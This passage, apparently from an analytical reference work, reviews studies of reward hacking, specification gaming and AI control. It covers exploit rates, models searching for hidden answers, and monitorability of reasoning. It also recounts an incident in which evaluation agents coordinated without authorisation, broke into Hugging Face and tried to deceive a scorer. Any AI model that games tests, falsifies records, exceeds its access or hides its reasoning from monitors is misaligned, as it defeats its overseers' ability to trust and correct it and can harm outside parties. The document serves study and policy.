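A likely reason is that the smallest model couldn't find the loopholes. Beigi and colleagues showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each hack solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and what explained any difference. The largest model gave clear answers to all three questions for 78% of the hacks, and the smallest for 10%. The language models in the 2022 measurements didn't need this kind of understanding to drift towards answers that their reward models overrated, so capability may matter most when the exploit itself takes skill.

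Three model sizes are too few to establish where a threshold lies or whether the rise continues. The researchers planned to include a model with 32 billion parameters, but the comparison stops at 14 billion. The 7-billion model also appears to be a base model and the 14-billion model one tuned to follow instructions, so tuning may account for part of the difference between their results. All three models are small for 2026, and the researchers had chosen the loopholes in advance.

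Understanding a loophole also did not determine whether a model used it. Llama 3 8B Instruct explained 82% of the hacks, the highest share among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but its hack rate was 48%, lower than that of the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed the behaviour.

### Same base model, different training

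*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on technical work such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers, inventing the results of a skipped step, or altering the code that measured the agent's performance. Thaman checked the answers outside the agent's reach and searched the logs of each run for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

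Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and had little to do with success rates. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks with no recorded exploits, while OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rates is about 0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. Part of that correlation may arise because exploits can produce correct answers.

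A comparison between two DeepSeek models gives more evidence about the effect of training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, with a similar difference in all four families of tasks. Their success rates were fairly close, at 77.8% and 81.2%. The 95% confidence intervals for the exploit rates, 0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

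Neither model trained on this benchmark, so they differ in past optimisation pressure, applied to other tasks and other proxies. R1-Zero seems to have acquired the tendency before it was tested here. However, the two models differ in everything that DeepSeek did after pretraining, so the cause may be something other than reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational for that reason.

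Other companies' models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning models, which rely much more on reinforcement learning, ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. But a newer and more capable model can exploit less. At Anthropic, the rate fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for the later Sonnet 4.5, which also succeeded more often. Thaman does not claim to have ruled out capability or training data as explanations, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

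### Smaller gaps, or just better programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that the proxy gap, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones, shrinks as models get stronger. Coding agents were given 30 programs to build, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run the visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test asked for both in one query. The specification required such combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.

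All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge test called MMLU, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. But when every visible score is close to 100%, the gap is essentially the share of hidden tests that the program fails. The result therefore shows little more than that stronger models write better programs. It doesn't establish which models cheat more, so it gives only limited support to the rival view that capability brings a system closer to what people want.

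Inability or neglect seems to explain most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had written each feature separately and never built the shared structure that would let the features work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and the researchers do not regard it as deliberate gaming.

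They also added visible tests that combined features. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been capable of the work and had lacked only the feedback from such tests. On a C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations too difficult.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also come from an omission in the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, using an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The established suite contained only valid programs, so the work had never involved rejecting invalid ones.

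A customer may not care which explanation is right, since the program fails either way. It matters more to a regulator or a developer, who should respond to inability with better models or more thorough tests, but to cheating with limits on what the agent can see and change.

### Harder tasks

The results are most consistent for task difficulty. Thaman made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and misleading material, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which had no exploits on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither of these two increases is statistically significant on its own, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman's explanation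 is again the argument from effort, that exploits appear when they are simpler than the honest solution.

When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply in chains of five. The fifth step is the first that an agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses data the agent never sees. This plausibly explains the rise, since an agent has less reason to rely on honest work when it can't tell whether that work will pass. Thaman tested each model on only five chains of each length, so the exact shape of the rise is uncertain.

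*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Gui gave eight models 20 problems from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The real solutions are public, so Gui removed them from the projects' histories and cut off internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the answer on some problems, typically after its own attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's records first and then the rest of the machine. Opus 4.8 did this only once, on a problem about building software, where Gui considers such a search ordinary engineering.

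Attempts were concentrated on the harder problems, but Gui measured difficulty by how much a problem's score varied between repeated tries. Scores vary most on problems at the edge of a model's ability, and they don't vary at all when every try fails. The result therefore applies to problems that models sometimes solve, and it might not hold for problems they never solve.

The attempts also did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Excluding the one about building software, nine of the problems came from a video tool and a compiler project. GLM-5.3 searched for answers on three of those nine and its lighter Flash version on five, while Kimi K3 searched on three and the older Kimi K2.7 on none. The GLM results suggest that stronger models cheat less, but the Kimi results suggest the opposite.

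Gui thinks that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. This would fit the difference between V3 and R1-Zero, but Gui did not examine the models' training. Gui counted attempts rather than successes. The problems were chosen to be hard enough to provoke attempts, so attempts are probably less frequent in ordinary use.

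Long tasks also produced the largest gaps in SpecBench. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and long programs are also harder to write well, so this is weaker evidence about cheating than Thaman's.

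### More search against the same tests

Search and training against a fixed set of tests come closest to the optimisation pressure in the theory. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap as their agents kept revising a program and found that more search did not remove it. For agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the most severe cases often got worse. The typical gap stayed fairly flat with one search method, which always kept the best-scoring version so far.

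Selection can favour an exploit even when the model has already written a better program. In one run, an agent building a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then produced a program that only stored the right outputs for the visible tests, and this passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method chose this program over the genuine compiler because it judged versions by their visible scores.

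An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, found a clearer trend. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each program on its own, and the true objective was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. But a program that runs faster without speeding up training isn't necessarily a cheat, and the gap could grow without training becoming slower.

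In the contest-problem experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the true score did fall. As they trained the 14-billion-parameter model, its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall with reward models. The true score fell here because programs that didn't work could still pass all the incomplete tests. Heavy-tailed errors can't be the cause, since a pass rate doesn't have them.

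Frequent hacking began only around step 164, well after the true score had peaked. Between the two, the model increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests but only part of the complete set. A developer who watched only for blatant cheating would have noticed the problem late.

### Closing the loopholes

Exploit rates also depend on what the environment allows. Thaman repeated the tests after some simple hardening, which restricted the files an agent could read, tightened the checks on its output, protected the scoring code and verified each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single measure did as well on its own. Stricter protection of the scoring code cut exploits by 41.5%, and restricted file access cut them by 36.9%.

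This is good evidence that a control can be effective without reducing useful work, at least against known exploits. But Thaman's models had no further training after the change. Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three loopholes partway through training, when the hack rate was about 40%, and then continued training. The model switched to the remaining loophole, and within 60 steps its hack rate had reached between 49% and 61%, depending on which loophole was left open. Closing only some loopholes may therefore work for a model that has finished training but fail for one that is still learning.

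In another branch of the experiment, they rewarded the model for passing the complete tests instead. The hack rate dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the original proxy, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time. The model had evidently kept most of what it had learned about the loopholes, so good behaviour after a correction is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

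Access restrictions also have to hold. They held in Gui's experiment but failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What comparisons between models can support

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They decline to infer a general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates across different models. Such models differ in training and architecture as well as size, and researchers often test them with different prompts and tasks. They want any report of these rates to state the number of independent runs, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, and how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit. They also want it to establish whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

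Their warning applies fully to Thaman's ranking of 13 models and to the MMLU comparison in SpecBench. It applies less to the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, who trained every model size the same way, though the possible mix of base and tuned models is still a problem. It hardly applies to Thaman's result on harder tasks, which compares each model with itself.

How evaluators count exploits can change a model's measured capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting cheating runs as successes gives a longer estimate than counting them as failures. METR did not consider the figures robust.

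Results from a single model can't show whether stronger models cheat more in general. But the higher estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is more than 23 times the lower one, so its position on a graph of cheating against capability depends heavily on which estimate is used. A rule that took effect at a horizon of 100 hours would cover the model under one scoring method but not under another.

The better-controlled results support only a limited link between capability and cheating. A system must be able to find and carry out an exploit, and the smallest model in the contest-problem experiment apparently could not. Once a system has that ability, its training seems to strongly influence whether it cheats, which would explain why Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful but had very different exploit rates. Harder tasks make shortcuts more attractive relative to honest work. More optimisation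 against the same flawed tests makes an exploit more likely to be found and selected, though it can also produce real improvements.

For a fixed task, exploitation might rise with capability and then fall once a model can easily solve the task as intended. None of these experiments tests one task across that whole range of capability, so this is a guess.

Experiments give fair support to the premise that stronger optimisation widens the proxy gap when "stronger" means more pressure on a flawed proxy, but much less when it means more general ability. A control based only on capability scores would have treated Opus 4.5 and o3 much alike. Still, a proxy that looked safe can fail with a larger model, as the highway merge and the jump from 8% to 48% both show. That is a strong reason to repeat safety tests whenever capability rises, on tasks hard enough to make cheating worthwhile.

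## How strict controls should be as capability grows

An exploit rate measures how often a system cheats, but it isn't enough to determine how much effort or money should go into preventing the cheating. In the experiments described so far, a successful cheat usually produced a wrong score in a test environment and did no other damage. Anyone arguing for tighter controls has to explain why the same tendency would do more harm in a stronger system, and why the benefits of the extra control would outweigh its downsides.

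### Larger effects, hidden failures and more autonomy

A more capable system's actions can have larger effects. A weak coding agent can fake its test results by editing one file, but a strong one might find and alter the software that grades it. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an analysis by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the gravest actions, such as escaping a developer's control or quietly sabotaging the developer's security, are so difficult that only a very capable system could carry them out.

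Failures also become harder for a supervisor to notice. Stronger systems produce more work than a reviewer can check, and they are better at making bad work look good. Redwood Research adds that more of their reasoning may be opaque, meaning it happens inside the model and never appears as text. Developers could then train a system that strategically deceives them and not find out.

People also give useful systems more autonomy. A shop that reviews every line from a weak coding agent will probably stop once the agent's work is reliably good, then let it run overnight with the passwords to the payment system. The shop could choose not to, but as the agent improves, it would give up more useful work by refusing.

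These effects multiply. Suppose a new coding agent cheats as often per task as the old one, but each undetected failure does ten times the damage, reviewers miss failures twice as often, and the company gives the agent ten times as much work. The expected harm would be 200 times as great.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. The two main accounts are METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

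The true objective was to find out whether a model could exploit the given vulnerability, but the proxy, OpenAI's scorer, only checked whether the agent submitted the right flag. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, and as METR and Redwood Research understand it, submitting them would have earned a perfect score. But some agents had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They therefore spent days trying to deceive a check that OpenAI had never implemented, and OpenAI reports that this did not raise their scores.

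OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Harder tasks also raised exploit rates in Thaman's experiments, and an impossible task is the extreme case, since honest work can't succeed.

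METR and Redwood Research inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. They recorded every reason given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was for about 30%. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and only secondarily to steal answers. None of the listed motives was a wish to harm Hugging Face, so the ordinary pursuit of a score seems to have been enough to lead to the attack.

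This evidence about motive is fairly weak. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the classification, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. The investigators also found that these instances tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

The incident illustrates both larger effects and greater autonomy. Agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some had budgets large enough to work for days, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. METR and Redwood Research think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. If so, testing one agent at a time would underestimate the risk of running thousands.

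It is less clear that the agents' capability made the failure hard to notice. About 7% of the records that METR and Redwood Research examined contained entries agents had falsified, but all the falsified entries they found were small and obvious tests. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI was also not running its usual monitors on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that adding the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

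OpenAI ran those tests itself, after using hindsight to improve its monitors, and the independent investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked. If the results are right, the incident is mostly a reason to use existing controls wherever strong systems run. OpenAI's models had weaker safeguards in the laboratory than in its public products, although the laboratory task was to break into software.

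The incident also doesn't isolate the effect of capability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. Neither account gives how many agents each model started with, so these shares can't show which model was more prone to attack. But OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model, which suggests that training mattered as well as ability.

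### When a model's reasoning is harder to read

The monitors that OpenAI had left off work by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers. Monitoring this text can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It works only if the text reveals what the model is doing.

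In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

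These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so they are stronger evidence that it can hide than that it tends to. OpenAI also found no sign that the model conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text. Still, a control that relies on readable reasoning has evidently become less dependable in a more capable model.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, but they try not to train on the reasoning itself because doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions.

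A model's design also affects how strict controls should be. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. The experts feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability. Such a standard would directly address how legible a model's reasoning is, whatever the model's general ability.

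### A small model of stringency

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let a be the probability that an uncontrolled system does something seriously harmful, and L the loss if it does. A control of stringency s reduces the expected harm to aL exp(−s), so each extra unit removes about 63% of whatever harm remains. The control costs ks, where the price k includes the benefits that people forgo because of it. The total to minimise is

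aL exp(−s) + ks.

A little more stringency is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. At the best level the two are equal, so aL exp(−s) = k, which gives

s = ln(aL/k).

If aL is below k, even the first step costs more than it saves, and the best stringency is zero.

With aL = 1,000 and k = 10, the best stringency, s, is ln 100, or 4.6. The control costs 46 and leaves an expected harm of 10. If a more capable system raises aL, the expected harm without controls, tenfold and k stays fixed, s rises by ln 10, or 2.3, to 6.9. The control now costs 69, and the remaining harm is still 10. Stricter controls are clearly justified here, but the tenfold rise in harm raises the best stringency and its cost by only half.

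If forgone benefit raises k tenfold along with the harm, s doesn't change. The same controls now cost 460 and leave an expected harm of 100, ten times as much as before. People who would bear that harm might reasonably object, especially if most of the forgone benefit would have gone to the developer. The formula includes everyone's losses, but a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes will choose a stringency 2.3 units lower. That gap is a reason for outside rules even when a developer calculates carefully.

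Redwood Research's analysis gives rough guesses of how fast aL might rise. Without specific safeguards, an AI system that triples the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI systems seizing power from people. The figure rises to 5% for a system that speeds research up tenfold, and to 25% for one just capable of replacing human researchers entirely. If k is fixed, the best stringency rises by 3.0 from the first system to the second, and by 1.6 from the second to the third. If k rises in proportion to the speed-up, the first of these rises is only 1.8. Redwood Research calls its numbers very uncertain, but they show how much the best stringency depends on k, which safety arguments often leave out.

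### When more of the same control stops helping

The model so far assumes that a unit of control works equally well on every system. Astra's reasoning suggests otherwise. Suppose a control weakens by a factor g, so that it takes g units to do what one unit did before. The expected harm becomes aL exp(−s/g), and the best stringency is

s = g ln(aL/(gk)),

or zero once gk exceeds aL. In effect, the price of protection has risen from k to gk. For aL = 1,000 and k = 10, the results are as follows.

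| Weakening factor g | Best stringency s | Cost of control | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 46 | 10 | 56 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 78 | 20 | 98 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 230 | 100 | 330 |
| 37 | 36.8 | 368 | 370 | 738 |
| 60 | 30.6 | 306 | 600 | 906 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

As a control weakens, it is at first best to use more of it. Stringency peaks when gk reaches about 37% of the uncontrolled harm, then falls because each unit of control prevents too little harm to justify using as much of it. When g reaches 100, the control isn't worth using, even though the system is as dangerous as it would be with no control. Low stringency can therefore mean either that a system is safe or that the control has become useless.

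A developer should usually change its approach long before that point. Suppose the control is a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, and the alternative is to keep the agent off the network. Isolation costs five times as much per unit, because an isolated agent does less useful work, but it doesn't depend on what the agent writes. Isolation becomes the better choice once the monitor has weakened more than fivefold. With the best amount of isolation, the total cost of isolation and the remaining harm is 200.

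Whether to deploy the system at all depends on its benefits. If they are worth 300 before any control, isolation still leaves a net gain of 100. But if monitoring is the only control available, deployment stops being worthwhile when g passes about 8.7. Beyond that point, the formula still gives a higher level of monitoring, but only because it assumes the system will be deployed.

The smooth exponential also overstates what controls can achieve. If a tenth of the harmful acts leave no detectable trace, 100 of the original 1,000 units of harm remain however strict the monitoring is. The best stringency falls only from 4.6 to 4.5, but the remaining harm rises from 10 to 110. A regulator who asked only how strictly a company monitors its system would miss this increase.

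Another assumption is that a doesn't depend on s. The attack on Hugging Face suggests it can. The agents already had the right flags, but OpenAI found that many times they carried on because they believed a stricter scorer would reject the flags. Tighter checks on results can therefore lead a persistent agent to put more effort into deception, especially if its task has no honest solution. This drawback is smaller for limits on what the agent can reach, and for rewarding agents that report a task is impossible, which OpenAI has since begun to do in training.

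### Whether the need for strict controls will peak

Some writers on AI risk call the extra cost of keeping a technology safe its "safety tax". One argument holds that the tax for AI will rise to a peak and then fall. Early general-purpose systems have few ways to cause a catastrophe, so they need few costly safeguards. The danger is greatest when systems are mildly or moderately more capable than people. By the time they are far more capable, researchers should understand much better how to build systems that think safely without close supervision. AI systems would do much of that research themselves, and might also help companies and governments agree on safeguards.

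On this argument, one reason to expect a steep peak is that AI may automate capability research before safety research, because capability is easier to measure. An automated researcher needs some score to raise, and a good score for safety is hard to devise, so the proxy problem would affect the research meant to solve it.

In the stringency model, a peak is quite possible. Losses can't grow forever, and once a system could cause the worst outcome, any further fall in a reduces the need for control. Until then, stringency falls only if a falls faster than L/k rises. If each generation of systems could do ten times the damage and k stayed the same, halving a each time would still leave stringency rising by 1.6 per generation.

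Astra provides some evidence that better alignment, meaning closer agreement between what a system pursues and what people want, can lower a. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In the example where aL is 1,000 and k is 10, halving a reduces the best stringency from 4.6 to 3.9. But if the control also weakens by 25%, the best stringency returns to 4.6. OpenAI's published results can't show which effect is larger, because nobody has measured g.

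Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, so if the flags rely on that text, some of the fall in flags could reflect better concealment. Concealment is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authority in other evaluations. Even so, the evidence for a lower value of a becomes harder to check as reasoning becomes harder to read.

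Pachocki accepts that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but warns that alignment may not improve sufficiently faster than general intelligence. One alignment method trains a model on data that encourages good values, but he thinks further optimisation pressure can undo its effect. A model that has to achieve very hard objectives can learn to twist its apparently well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. If he is right, the training that makes a system more capable can also make it less aligned, so a developer can't assume that a favourable result from before that training still holds.

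The safety-tax argument also depends on AI systems doing trustworthy safety research. METR and Redwood Research saw a small example of this when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made an otherwise infeasible investigation possible in six days at OpenAI's offices, but it made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. Automation clearly reduced the work of oversight, but people still had to check the results and could check only some of them.

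The argument that risk peaks and then falls as capability grows gives little support to loosening controls now. It places the peak at systems somewhat more capable than people, so the risk from present systems would still be rising or close to its highest. The argument does weigh against permanently tying strictness to capability, since that would keep burdensome controls on systems that had become safe.

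Redwood Research objects to very early strictness for a different reason. It expects serious misalignment to become plausible before systems have enough ability and access to pose most of the danger. It therefore thinks demonstrations meant to trigger burdensome controls should focus on systems that are already highly capable and heavily used. The stringency model is consistent with this view when aL is below k. But waiting for a visible failure is risky if failures are also becoming easier to hide. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described the incident as a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

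Slowing down also delays defences against other AI systems, which raises k in the stringency model. Pachocki considers the need for these defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He still concludes that confidence in safety must limit how fast developers scale up their systems, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

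Restrictions and demands for evidence need not rise together. A well-aligned system may deserve more freedom than a weaker one that cheats, because its *a* is lower. But giving that freedom to a system that could do great damage requires stronger evidence that *a* is low, and tests of Astra suggest that the model's reasoning can provide less of that evidence than before.

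## How AI systems are sorted into risk tiers

How strict the controls should be depends on how likely a system is to do serious harm and how large the harm could be, and nobody can measure either directly. Regulators and companies therefore use indicators to sort systems into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of required controls. They choose the indicators, measure them for each system, combine the measurements by a rule, assign a tier, and review it when the system changes or they learn more.

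Proposals can be vague about measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on its threshold definitions or measurement methods.

Who assigns the tier also matters. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that developers can classify their own systems quickly, but without independent verification. Legal thresholds have more authority but are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent body certify each assignment using published evaluations.

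### Training compute and company size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American bills often set a higher threshold, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces to an executive order by President Biden.

In California, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a transparency report, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using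 its models internally.

The revenue test measures the developer's size, so two developers with identical models can have different duties. The test is meant to spare small companies. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggests a revenue cutoff of about $100 million for that reason.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, so a model with that ability could fall well below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, if developers spend more on training, ordinary models will cross it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. People who call the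 threshold outdated may therefore want opposite changes. The EU would have to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities, but raise it to cover only the leading models.

The European Commission had not committed to either. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the duties for the largest general-purpose models continued as planned. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so setting the threshold in the wrong place now has larger consequences.

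The argument for using compute as a first filter is that regulators can know it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The filter doesn't need to be very accurate if evaluations follow, because a harmless model that exceeds the compute threshold would only undergo an unnecessary evaluation.

Critics reply that nobody will evaluate the models the filter misses, so later steps can't correct those errors. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adds that much recent progress has come from later stages of training and from extra computation while a model works on an answer. A rule tied only to training scale is therefore probably incomplete.

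As a compromise, Toh and Jain suggest that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute can raise a system's tier, but low compute can't keep it low. This only works if someone also tests models below the compute threshold, which California's Act does not require. Compute is therefore a sensible way to decide which models to examine first, but low compute is weak evidence that a model is safe.

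### What capability tests miss

Capability evaluations measure danger more directly than compute does. To decide whether a system belongs in their top tier, Toh and Jain would give most weight to tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, would also define a frontier model by its capability, without a fixed compute threshold.

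The result of a risk assessment depends heavily on the choice of test. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review experiments on how much language models help novices with biology that could be misused. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The studies may differ in their models as well as their tasks, but a regulator who relied on the first would probably choose a lower tier than one who relied on the second.

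Evaluators also have to decide whether to test the bare model or the finished product. Chan and colleagues note that scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can make a system more capable than the bare model. A tier based on the bare model may therefore be too low for the finished product.

A test also becomes less useful once every strong model scores close to 100%, because it can no longer distinguish between them. If the questions leak into training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could when told to. Deliberate failure is a worse problem than saturation, because it can put a dangerous system in a low tier with an evaluation that seems to support the decision.

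### Autonomy, use and access

Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. A level 3 system works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions. That rating pushes it towards the top risk tier, whatever its capability scores.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades autonomy by the user's role. At L1 the user directs every action, at L4 the agent asks for approval only in specified risky situations, and at L5 the user can only watch. Only L5 automatically puts an agent in the top tier. An agent that works alone for days but asks before taking certain risks could therefore be in the top tier under MAIAM and the middle tier under ARC.

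Both scales mainly record what people have permitted a system to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, so a classification based on their intended setup would have understated their autonomy.

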